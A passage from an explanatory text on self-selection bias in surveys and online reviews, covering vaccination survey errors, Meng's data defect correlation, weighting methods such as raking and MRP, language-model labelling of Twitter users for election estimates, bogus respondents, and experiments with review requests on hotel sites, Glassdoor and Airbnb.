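The CDC's counts could also be wrong, since some vaccinations reached its records late and the researchers had to estimate how many doses in Texas went to adults. They repeated their calculations with the official figure up to 10% higher or lower. By mid-May about 62% of adults had received a dose, so a 10% error would be about 6 percentage points. That could account for all of the Axios-Ipsos error but less than half of the error in each of the other two surveys.

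Some of Delphi-Facebook's error came from who answered. People with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample in March, compared with 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the education gap can't explain all of the error, because Household Pulse weighted its results by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May.

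Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to imitate Delphi-Facebook's weights. The estimate rose by one point, to 37%. Delphi-Facebook's estimate for about the same time was 46%, and the CDC figure was 35%. The difference in weights therefore explains little of the gap between the two surveys.

Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls checked against the CDC figure also missed it. In India, Yang and colleagues found that a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, designed as a random sample, overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points on average. The Facebook survey there was off by 37 points, making its 25,000 weekly responses about as accurate as a random sample of two people.

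*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) found similar problems in Germany when it compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official vaccination records. The median error was 9.8 percentage points, and in 29 of the surveys the official figure fell outside the stated uncertainty range. Many of those surveys had contacted people at random. Most early surveys underestimated vaccination and most later ones overestimated it, so an error measured at one time would have been a poor predictor of later errors.

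### Margins of error

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the sample size. This formula does not include the data defect correlation. The margin measures how much the result would vary if the same process produced another sample, and a biased process can give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

For the hotel's 59 reviews, the margin of error is 12 points, giving a range of roughly 22% to 46% unhappy. With 590 reviews from the larger hotel, the margin shrinks to 4 points, giving a range of 30% to 38%. The true share is 10% in both cases. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

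After allowing for the weights, a week's 250,000 Delphi-Facebook responses were equivalent to about 170,000 random ones by Kish's measure, which gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Axios-Ipsos had a larger margin, about 3 points, but it was a much better guide to that survey's actual error.

### Why the correlation needs an outside benchmark

Calculating ρ, the correlation between taking part and holding an opinion, requires data on people who did not take part. Everyone in the sample has an *R* of 1, so there is no variation in *R* to compare with their opinions. Researchers therefore cannot use the sample alone to calculate the error with Meng's formula and subtract it.

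The same 59 reviews could come from the hotel where 10% of guests are unhappy and ρ is 0.20, or from the worse one where 34% are unhappy and ρ is about zero. The known share of people who responded limits ρ, but usually to a range too wide to be useful.

Researchers can calculate ρ only when they already know the answer they wanted from the survey, for example from an election result or a vaccination record. They can use Meng's formula to explain an error after the fact, but the formula alone does not correct it.

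A correlation from an earlier survey might still help correct a later one. Chooi took the average correlation for Trump in 2016, used it to estimate the error in each state in 2024, and subtracted that from the unweighted result. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5, using only information available before the election. The correction worked because the correlations in the two years were similar. The survey reached about 3 in every 10,000 voters. At that rate, changing the assumed correlation by 0.001 moves a candidate's share by nearly 3 points, so a modest shift in who responds could make the correction inaccurate.

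### Correlations that vary with the question

A survey has a different data defect correlation (ρ) for each question, and the correlation for the same question can change over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Delphi-Facebook survey, argue in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that this makes ρ a poor measure of a survey's overall quality.

In their example, half the population responds at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%. When 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%. When those figures rise to 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation between responding and being vaccinated almost triples, although each group's response rate stays the same. Bradley and colleagues accept that the rising correlation in their data need not mean that response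 behaviour changed. But they argue that a large error on one question shows the sample is unrepresentative, and that anyone using it for other questions must justify trusting it there.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that a correlation calculated from a survey's total error includes error from false answers. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, and an intimidating interviewer gets everyone in a random sample to claim they are. Meng's formula would return a large correlation even though there was no self-selection.

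Question wording may have had a milder effect on the vaccination surveys. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with answers including "Yes, I have received the vaccine" and "Yes, someone else". Unvaccinated people may have found that easier to answer honestly than a direct question about themselves. Bradley and colleagues agree that the wording may have contributed to the difference between the surveys, and say that their effective sample sizes measure error from every source. The 17-point error therefore doesn't measure self-selection alone, and nobody tested how much the wording mattered by giving the different questions to the same people.

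### Tracking change and comparing groups

Reinhart and Tibshirani say that their survey was designed to detect changes in COVID symptoms and compare places, and that a stable bias does little harm to those uses. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows how much weight someone has gained.

The bias may change even if people's willingness to respond stays the same. Suppose that the next season 200 of the hotel's 1,000 guests are unhappy instead of 100, 600 are satisfied, and each group reviews at the same rate as before. Then 40 of the 74 reviews, or 54%, are unhappy. The share of unhappy reviews has risen by 20 points, twice the 10-point rise in the share of unhappy guests.

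Delphi-Facebook estimated changes in the vaccination rate more accurately than the rate itself. Yang and colleagues found that its typical weekly sample was as accurate as about 15 random responses for estimating the rate, but about 10,000 for estimating the change from one week to the next. Most of the bias was the same in both weeks, so it cancelled out of the change. Bradley and colleagues nevertheless reported that the survey considerably overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Both findings are correct, because the median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but the errors mostly went in the same direction and added up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks from early February to mid-May. The official rate rose from 16% to 62% in that time, while the survey's rose from 21% to 77%.

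The survey's ranking of the states also improved as vaccination spread. Bradley and colleagues found that its agreement with the CDC's ranking rose from 0.31 in late March to 0.78 in May, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the states had similar vaccination rates in March, so they would have been hard to rank in any survey. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as Delphi-Facebook did on 27 March, one of its worst dates.

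Self-selection can cause less error in a comparison between groups than in an overall estimate if the groups have similar biases. In the CDC data, the vaccination rate was typically 7 points higher among women than among men, and Delphi-Facebook estimated the gap at 5 points. Yang and colleagues calculate that Delphi-Facebook's responses were as accurate as about 2,000 random ones for measuring this gap, compared with 7 for the overall rate in the same analysis.

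## Correcting the result with weights and statistical models

Weighting reviews by group, as with the leisure and business guests earlier, corrects a summary only to the extent that the recorded traits explain the link between guests' opinions and whether they write reviews. The best way to calculate the weights depends on what the hotel knows about its guests.

### Poststratification

At a second hypothetical hotel, 78% of the 1,000 guests are satisfied. Business guests are harder to please than leisure guests and four times as likely to write a review. Within each group, satisfied and unhappy guests are equally likely to write one.

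| Guests | Number | Satisfied guests | Review rate | Reviews | Satisfied reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 600 | 540 (90%) | 5% | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| Business | 400 | 240 (60%) | 20% | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 11% | 110 | 75 (68%) |

The raw reviews put satisfaction at 68%. To poststratify them, the hotel sorts the reviews into groups, or *cells*, finds the satisfied share in each cell, and averages the cells according to how many guests they contain:

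(600 × 90% + 400 × 60%) / 1,000 = 78%.

In general, if cell *j* contains *N*ⱼ members of the population and its respondents have an average opinion of *y*ⱼ, the estimate is

Σ *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ.

Weighting each review by the number of guests it represents produces the same answer. Here each leisure review represents 20 guests and each business review represents 5.

The hotel needs to know which cell each reviewer belongs to and how many guests each cell contains. It also has to assume that, within each cell, guests who wrote reviews have the same average opinion as guests who didn't.

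Suppose instead that unhappy guests in each group write at twice the rate in the table. Leisure guests now leave 27 satisfied reviews and 6 unhappy ones, and business guests leave 48 and 64. The raw figure falls to 52%, and weighting raises it only to 66%, because satisfaction appears to be 82% among leisure guests and 43% among business guests.

Smaller cells can make the assumption more believable, since people who share many traits are more alike. But smaller cells also contain fewer reviews. Ten traits with two values each make 1,024 cells, which is more than the number of guests at this hotel.

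### The cost of unequal weights

When a few respondents carry large weights, the result depends heavily on what those few happened to say. Kish's measure of effective sample size estimates the cost:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

At the second hotel, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 14,000, so the 110 reviews have an effective size of 71. This rule of thumb assumes that weights are unrelated to opinions. But here the leisure guests carry the large weights and mostly agree with one another, so the actual chance error is no larger than for 110 guests picked at random.

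The loss of precision can be much larger. If 99 respondents have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the sample of 100 has an effective size of 8.5. Pollsters often cap extreme weights for this reason, accepting some bias to reduce noise. A cap of 5 would raise the effective size to 87, but the people that respondent represents would then be underrepresented.

### Raking and inverse-probability weighting

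Poststratification requires a population count for every combination of traits, but researchers often know only the totals for each trait separately. In that case, they can use *raking*, which adjusts the weights to match one trait's totals, then the next trait's, and repeats until the weighted sample matches all of them.

Suppose a hotel knows that 60% of its guests came for leisure and that half came from abroad, but not how the two traits overlap. It has 100 reviews:

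| | Leisure, domestic | Leisure, foreign | Business, domestic | Business, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| After matching leisure and business | 20.0 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 11.4 |
| After matching domestic and foreign | 20.6 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 11.1 |

The first step doubles the weight of leisure reviews and reduces the weight of business reviews. Domestic guests then make up 48.6% of the total, so the second step raises them to 50%. That pushes leisure guests slightly below 60%, and another round brings them closer to it. Raking relies on the same assumption as poststratification, and also assumes that the separate traits account for the response rate of each combination of traits. If foreign business guests were unusually unlikely to leave reviews for reasons that did not affect other foreign guests or other business guests, raking would not fully correct for it.

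*Inverse-probability weighting* starts from each person's chance of taking part. If person *i* has the opinion *y*ᵢ and an estimated chance *p*ᵢ, the estimate is

Σ(*y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*p*ᵢ).

At the second hotel, the chances of taking part, 5% and 20%, give weights of 20 and 5, as before. The method is more useful when there are many traits, or traits like age that don't divide neatly into cells, because a statistical model can estimate the chances from all of them together. The researcher needs individual records for people who did not take part, or for a reference sample of the population. The model must estimate the chances correctly, and everyone must have some chance of taking part.

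Researchers sometimes use these weights as a check. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses that AI models had generated from their papers, and 6,749 took part. Respondents and nonrespondents were similar on every trait the researchers could observe, and inverse-probability weights barely changed the results. But scientists who distrust AI may have been more likely to ignore the invitation, and neither check would reveal this unless distrust was correlated with one of those traits.

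### Tests of weighting on opt-in surveys

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Pew researchers Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested raking, inverse-probability weighting, matching and combinations of the three on more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels. Matching keeps the interviews that most resemble a reference sample and discards the rest. They compared the weighted results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. They ran every method twice, first with demographic traits such as age, sex, race and education, and then with party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian added.

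Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Demographic weights reduced it to about 7.6, and the best method with the extra traits reduced it to 6.0, a reduction of only about 30% from the unweighted error.

The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the political traits cut the average error by a further 1.4 points, while no elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The political traits helped mostly on questions related to politics. On questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, the average error was 22.3 points without weights, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with the political traits added. On questions about personal finances, the political traits made the results slightly worse.

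More interviews did not help much either. With raking on all the traits, the average error was 6.3 points for samples of both 2,000 and 8,000, even though the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. The extra interviews came from the same kinds of people, and the available traits did not capture all the ways those people differed from the rest of the population.

Pew later applied the same weighting to three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) reports average errors of 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. Some bias remained in the panels even after weighting. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights included voter registration and volunteering. People who agree to join a survey panel also seem to be unusually willing to vote.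 The opt-in samples did better on this question, with errors of 3 points or less.

### Respondents who give false answers

Weights also assume that people describe themselves truthfully. Mercer and Lau found that 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the random panels. Among respondents who said they were Hispanic, 19% did. Many of the questions were about uncommon things, such as receiving workers' compensation, so hardly anyone could honestly say yes to ten. Mercer and Lau attribute much of the opt-in error to *bogus respondents*, who click through surveys to collect the reward.

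If respondents falsely claim to be young or Hispanic, weighting up young and Hispanic respondents can add to the error. The samples had average errors of about 11 points for each group.

Bogus respondents are hard to remove. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three methods on 11,114 people surveyed just after the 2024 US election. The first used trap questions, such as whether the person had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). The second used a commercial screening service. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a record in a national voter file.

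Before any filtering, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions. Trap questions reduced this to 1% and the screening service to 2%, but voter-file matching increased it to 12%. Nearly half the sample had refused to give contact details, and these people were mostly genuine, with only 3% answering "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching therefore removed many careful respondents who valued their privacy and kept some bogus ones whose details matched.

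All three screening methods made one result slightly worse, increasing the survey's existing overestimate of Democratic support. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, so their false answers had partly cancelled out the sample's Democratic lean.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

To weight on many traits at once, a researcher needs an opinion estimate for cells with few respondents or none. *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, or MRP, gets these estimates from a model. In place of each cell's raw average, the researcher fits a regression such as

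log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + age effect + sex effect + education effect + state effect,

where *p* is the chance that someone in the cell holds the opinion. The regression then predicts *p* for every cell, and the researcher averages the predictions using population counts, exactly as in poststratification. An estimate for older women in Ohio can draw on the answers of older men, younger women and other people in Ohio, even if no older woman there took part.

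"Multilevel" refers to how the model handles thin data. It treats the effects of, say, the 50 states as draws from a normal curve and estimates how widely they vary. It then pulls the effect for a state with few respondents towards the average. In a simple version with one set of groups, the estimate for a group of *n* people is

[*n* / (*n* + *k*)] × group average + [*k* / (*n* + *k*)] × overall average,

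where *k* is the variance of opinions within groups divided by the variance between groups. Suppose *k* is 20, the overall average is 60% and one group's average is 80%. With 5 respondents in that group, the estimate is 64%. With 180, it is 78%.

MRP requires a population count for every combination of traits, which often means merging a census with other surveys. Like poststratification, it assumes that, within each cell, people's opinions do not affect whether they take part. The regression must also estimate opinion reasonably well in cells with little data. If age affects women's opinions differently from men's and the model leaves this out, its estimate for older women may be wrong. Because each question needs its own model, MRP suits a poll about one election better than a survey with a hundred questions.

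### The Xbox election polls

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known test of MRP on a self-selected sample. It analysed a poll that anyone on the Xbox gaming platform could answer during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

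Wang and colleagues sorted the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They fitted one regression for whether someone supported either major candidate and another for whether those who did preferred Barack Obama, then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls. Their estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote on the day before the election was 0.6 points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points.

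The estimates were fairly accurate even for groups that rarely play on an Xbox. The estimate of Obama's support among women aged 65 and over was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The largest error among the 30 biggest subgroups was 7 points, for white moderates.

The huge sample made heavy weighting practical. Weighting the sexes correctly would by itself have reduced the effective sample size by about three-quarters, but still left more than 80,000 people. The choice of traits probably mattered more. A person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, so once the model includes them, opinion itself can have little further effect on who takes part. Few other subjects have traits that are so informative and so well measured in the population. For example, a council consulting on a street closure does not know how its residents felt about the last one.

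Adjusting for party also changes how much opinion appears to move during a campaign. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) applied that adjustment to the Xbox panel and found that much of the movement in the 2012 polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on the Xbox research, explains that a candidate's supporters are more likely to answer surveys when the candidate is doing well. Suppose voters are evenly split and 2% of each side usually respond. If one candidate has a bad debate and only 1.8% of that candidate's supporters respond, the candidate's share in the poll drops from 50% to 47.4%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting by party would remove most of that false drop.

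### Estimating votes from Twitter accounts

Unlike the Xbox players, the people studied in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2026) answered no questions about themselves. Cerina and Duch collected tweets mentioning Trump or Biden from 492,539 users before the 2020 US presidential election. For a sample of 4,459 users, they gave a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten of the person's tweets along with their name, location and profile description. The model chose the most likely category for the person's age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. The researchers shuffled the order of the questions they put to the model because its earlier answers could influence its later ones. They then treated the labels as survey responses and used MRP to estimate the vote in each state.

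Twitter posed the harder kind of selection problem, because support for a candidate may itself affect whether someone posts about politics there. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction from the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng. Take one option, such as voting Republican. If *n*₁ people in the sample and *N*₁ in the population chose it, and *n*₀ and *N*₀ did not, the correction subtracts

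log[(*n*₁/*N*₁) / (*n*₀/*N*₀)]

from the log odds that the model estimates for every cell.

Suppose 5% of satisfied guests and 10% of unhappy guests at the second hotel leave reviews, whether they came for leisure or business. The leisure reviews are 27 satisfied to 6 unhappy, or odds of 4.5, and the business reviews are 12 to 16, or odds of 0.75. Poststratification would again give 66%. But if the hotel knows from another source that 780 guests were satisfied and 220 were not, it can calculate that satisfied guests reviewed at half the rate of the others: (39/780) / (22/220) = 0.5. Dividing both odds by 0.5 gives 9 and 1.5, which correspond to the true satisfaction rates of 90% for leisure guests and 60% for business guests.

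The correction worked out satisfaction for each group from the overall figure, which the hotel had to know already. The formula also assumes that opinion is the only thing affecting who reviews, and that its effect is the same in both groups. If business guests also reviewed at four times the leisure rate, as in the earlier example, the formula would put overall satisfaction at 85%, which contradicts the 78% used as its input.

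In the researchers' simulations, uncorrected MRP on samples selected by opinion had about 9 points more bias than MRP on random samples. The correction reduced this to 1.5 points. It needed the true national shares, which nobody has before an election, so for 2020 the researchers substituted the average of the national forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls. Because not voting was one of the options, the method also needs an estimate of turnout. Their estimates of overall support therefore depend heavily on conventional polling, while the tweets help show how the states differ.

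The table shows how accurately each method estimated the margin between the two main parties in each state. It includes a larger sample of users with only five tweets each, and results from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers labelled Twitter users and also reported their own voting plans.

| Data | People | Average bias | Typical error | States inside the 90% range |
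|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, ten tweets | 4,459 | 5 points too Democratic | 6 points | 65% |
| Model's labels, five tweets | 30,154 | 9 points too Democratic | 10 points | 14% |
| Workers' labels | 4,293 | 9 points too Democratic | 11 points | 47% |
| Workers' own votes | 2,492 | None | 9 points | 84% |
| American National Election Study, with the same MRP | 8,280 | None | 3 points | 100% |
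| FiveThirtyEight | – | 4 points too Democratic | 5 points | 88% |

With ten tweets per person, the estimates were nearly as accurate as FiveThirtyEight's, but their uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Using seven times as many people with five tweets each made both the errors and the ranges worse. Republicans remained underrepresented in all the Twitter samples after the correction.

State results are fairly easy to predict because most states vote much as they did last time. Adding the national change to each state's 2016 margin gives a typical error of 3 points, although that change was known only after the 2020 election. A harder test is to predict which states will move more than the country as a whole. The ten-tweet estimates explained 22% of that variation for the Democrats and over 40% for the Republicans, compared with about 60% for FiveThirtyEight for each party.

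### Labelling errors and a test on a new election

The language model and the human workers assigned the same 2020 vote to about 81% of the accounts they both labelled. But the model gave the same label to only 71 of the 354 people whom the workers expected not to vote.

Labels for other traits were less reliable. Cerina and Duch estimate that, in a sample of 1,000, switching from the workers' labels to the model's would move 590 people into the group earning over $100,000, 183 into the college-educated group, and 264 out of the group that voted Democratic in 2016. Nobody knew the users' real traits, so these figures measure disagreement, and either side could be wrong. MRP relies on the labels to put people in the right cells. If the model mistakes a poor Republican for a rich one, that person's vote distorts the estimate for rich voters and, after weighting, the total.

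GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data also included material from after the 2020 election, so it may have contained the result. The researchers think it unlikely that the model adjusted individual labels to match a national result, but could not rule it out.

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) avoided this problem by publishing five polls during the 2024 campaign, using a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. It searched X (formerly Twitter) for trending topics as well as the candidates' names, to avoid sampling only people who follow politics closely. The final poll used 1,054 users and correctly predicted the winner of 50 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC). Assuming that each would vote for the same party as in 2020 would have got 45 right, so the method identified most of the changes. One election can't establish how often the method would work, and the poll gave Trump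 only a 65% chance of winning.

Applying the method to other subjects is harder. Cerina and Duch say that people must post about the topic often and clearly, which rules out many taboo topics and many that are too dull to mention, such as which razors people buy. Researchers also need detailed population counts, which many countries lack, and a trustworthy estimate of the overall level of opinion.

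### Selection models and small random samples

Without an outside figure, a researcher can try to model the decision to take part. The economist James Heckman developed the standard *selection model* in the 1970s. It has one equation for people's opinions and another for their willingness to answer, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. If both parts follow normal curves,

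average among respondents = population average + *r*σ × φ(*c*)/Φ(*c*).

Here Φ(*c*) is the share of people who respond, φ(*c*) is the height of the normal curve at *c*, σ is the standard deviation of opinions, and *r* is the correlation between opinion and willingness to answer. This correlation differs from the data defect correlation, which uses whether people actually answered.

The researcher can estimate *r* if something affects whether people respond but not what they think. Suppose a hotel sends reminders to half its guests, chosen at random. Without a reminder, 5.9% of guests write reviews, averaging 3.80 stars, while 20% of those reminded write reviews, averaging 3.92. The ratio φ(*c*)/Φ(*c*) is 1.99 for the first group and 1.40 for the second. The average rating rises by 0.12 as the ratio falls by 0.59, so *r*σ is about −0.2. The ratio would be zero if everyone responded, so extending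 the line through these two points to zero gives an estimated average of 4.2 stars for all guests.

That last step extrapolates to the 80% of guests who stayed silent even after a reminder, and the estimate of their opinions depends entirely on the assumed normal curve. A different curve could fit the same reviews and give a different answer. The method also assumes that the reminder doesn't change the ratings people give, which would be false if it annoyed them or made them feel more generous. The life-satisfaction estimate by Lafférs and colleagues depends on a similar extrapolation.

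A small random sample gives stronger evidence. If the second hotel picks 100 guests at random and gets them all to answer, its estimate of satisfaction will typically be off by about 4 points, compared with 12 for the weighted reviews when unhappy guests wrote at twice the usual rate. The hotel can also use the random sample as the outside figure in King and Zeng's correction, and use the more numerous reviews to estimate how groups differ.

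Any error in the random sample would carry over into the corrected result. Some of the 100 guests may also refuse to answer, which would make the anchor partly self-selected, like the panels that overestimated turnout by 8 or 9 points. Opinion can also change after the sample is taken, so an anchor that was once accurate may no longer be.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who doesn't want to assume anything about silent people can calculate the full range of possible answers. At the first hotel, 20 of the 59 reviewers were unhappy and 941 guests wrote nothing. If none of the silent guests were unhappy, the total is 20 of 1,000 guests, or 2%. If all of them were unhappy, the total is 961, or 96%. As long as the reviews are honest, the true share must lie between these limits. The gap between the limits always equals the share of people who said nothing.

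Modest assumptions can narrow the range of possible values. If the hotel is confident unhappy guests are at least as likely to write as everyone else, the share of unhappy guests can't be higher than the 34% among reviewers. If it also believes they are at most ten times as likely to write, the share must be at least 5%. The true share is 10%, which means unhappy guests are 4.6 times as likely to write.

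A range of 5% to 34% may be too wide to choose between two hotels, but it is enough to reject a claim that half the guests were unhappy. A reader who finds the "ten times" limit implausible can replace it and recalculate the range. Narrowing the range without such assumptions requires answers from more of the guests who didn't respond. If 90% of guests had responded, the worst-case range would be 10 points wide.

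## Changing who answers through reminders, payment and selection by lot

Getting more people to answer makes a summary more accurate only if the groups' response rates become more equal. At the first hotel, 34% of the reviews were unhappy because unhappy guests were the most likely to write. If a reminder doubled every group's review rate, that share would not change. If it added 10 percentage points to each rate, the 100 extra reviews would include each group in proportion to its share of the guests, and the unhappy share of all reviews would fall to 30 out of 159, or 19%.

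### Asking guests to post a review

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied a group of more than 4,000 hotels that sent guests a private satisfaction survey. From 2014, the group asked about a quarter of the guests who completed the survey, chosen at random, to post a review on its website as well. Karaman had the private ratings of 389,789 guests, including those who never posted anything. The fitted model implies these chances of posting:

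| Private rating | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, guests who gave a 1 were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7, but with a request they were only 1.6 times as likely. The response to the requests was unusually high, perhaps because these guests had just agreed to fill in a survey.

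The requests made the posted ratings less extreme but did not make the average more accurate. Karaman simulated a typical hotel whose guests privately rated it 4.41 stars out of five. Its posted reviews would average 4.51 if the hotel asked everyone and 4.49 if it asked nobody, because delighted guests were overrepresented to a similar degree in both cases. The private ratings are an imperfect benchmark, since only about 2% of guests answered the survey.

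Requests can also affect unprompted reviews. *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared hotels' reviews on Tripadvisor and Expedia after Tripadvisor introduced a programme that let hotels collect reviews directly from guests. Hotels that joined got 34.3% more reviews and their average rating rose by 0.15 stars, but the number of unprompted reviews fell by 15.5%. Gao and colleagues think the requests weakened some guests' own motivation to write.

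Karaman found that asking for reviews on one website may affect the reviews left on another. After some hotels spent a week asking for reviews on their own site, they received 48% fewer one-star reviews on Tripadvisor over 120 days. That is a surprisingly large drop for one week of requests, and it is based on only a few dozen reviews. No other star rating changed significantly.

### Reminders and forgetting

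Some people with moderate opinions may intend to write a review and then forget. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, modelled this by giving each customer who has not yet posted a daily chance *r* of writing a review. Those who do not write that day have a chance φ of forgetting about it for good. The share who ever write is then

*r* / [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − φ)].

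Suppose each customer has a 2% chance of writing a review each day, but the daily chance of forgetting is 5% after an extreme experience and 10% after a moderate one. Eventually, 29% of customers with extreme experiences write a review, compared with 17% of those with moderate ones. Extreme experiences are therefore overrepresented in the reviews, even though they didn't make customers any keener to write.

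The researchers tested this with a European travel website, which emailed customers a reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip, with the delay chosen at random. This let them compare customers who had and had not yet received the reminder the same number of days after travelling. Extreme reviews were 10% less common after a reminder.

The paper's model predicts that a reminder would have increased the share of extreme reviews if strong feelings simply made writing more rewarding. The result therefore supports the forgetting explanation, provided the model's other assumptions hold. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, a later version of the paper, describes the cause more broadly as a difference in how quickly people drop out. Under either explanation, a reminder email can recover some of the missing opinions without any payment.

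### Paying for employer reviews

Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, lets first-time visitors look at three items, such as salaries or reviews, before they must contribute something to see more. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared reviews written in response to this rule with voluntary ones, using a sample of 188,623.

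Voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely than prompted ones to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five, after adjusting for traits such as age and education. The averages differed by only 0.035 stars, but some industries changed places in the rankings. For example, consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews and below it in the voluntary ones. The two kinds of reviewer may also have differed in ways not adjusted for, and the data did not show the opinions of employees who wrote no review.

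Marinescu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 639 workers on Mechanical Turk. They required half of them to rate their main employer and let the others decline. Without an incentive, 67% of those with a choice gave a rating. A bonus of 15 cents, on top of the 20 cents everyone earned, raised this to 84%. A message about helping other people choose jobs raised it to 82%, though that increase could be due to chance. A bonus of 5 cents made no difference.

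Without an incentive, voluntary ratings were lower than compulsory ones. The paper's preliminary version gives averages of 2.30 and 4.02 stars, which probably exaggerates the gap. The statistical test includes everyone in both groups, even the third of the voluntary group who declined to rate, so the 2.30 average seems to count refusals as zeros. Without the refusals, the average would be about 3.4 stars. With the larger bonus or the message about helping others, voluntary ratings no longer differed detectably from compulsory ones. However, each condition had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias.

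### Paying for first reviews on Airbnb

A much larger experiment also measured what happened to later customers. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed 654,868 Airbnb listings that had been booked but had no reviews. Between April 2014 and May 2016, Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review about eight or nine days after their stay. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

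The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37%, and the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon did not change the ratings of guests who would have written anyway, the extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. Some of the opinions missing without the coupon were therefore less favourable. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on Tripadvisor, where requests raised the average.

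Many dissatisfied guests still left no review. Among listings in the coupon group, guests who did not write a review were more likely to have complained to Airbnb than those who did. Reviews in the coupon group also came from shorter and cheaper stays on average, which suggests that the $25 coupon mattered most to people on a budget.

### Why a less biased sample may not help buyers

Over the next 120 days, Airbnb listings in the coupon group got about 1% more bookings, but the bookings were shorter. Neither the total number of nights nor revenue changed detectably.

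Guests did not seem to benefit either. Complaint rates were about the same in both groups. Guests who later stayed at listings in the coupon group averaged 5.51 nights at Airbnb properties over the following year, compared with 5.59 for guests at the other listings. Fradkin and Holtz still found a small gap after adjusting for differences between the guests and their trips, and they interpret it as a sign that the coupons led to slightly worse matches between guests and listings.

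One possible reason is that paid reviewers were too generous. They gave five stars less often, but a five-star rating from them may have been a weaker sign of quality. Among listings whose first review gave five stars, those in the coupon group later got ratings about 0.02 stars lower than those in the other group. Fradkin and Holtz advise caution about this comparison because it includes only listings whose guests chose to write a review.

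The extra reviews were also unlikely to change buyers' decisions. Most listings soon got a review anyway, and the median wait for a first one was only six days shorter in the coupon group. Airbnb showed no star average until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star. Ratings of 5, 5 and 4 (average 4.67) would have been displayed as 4.5, as would ratings of 5, 4 and 4 (average 4.33). And a buyer persuaded by a review could not book a night that someone else had already taken.

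In other markets, extra reviews can help buyers. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) studied a South Korean clothing retailer that texted customers after delivery to ask for a review. The retailer stopped sending these texts each month when its free messages ran out, so whether a customer got one depended largely on the date.

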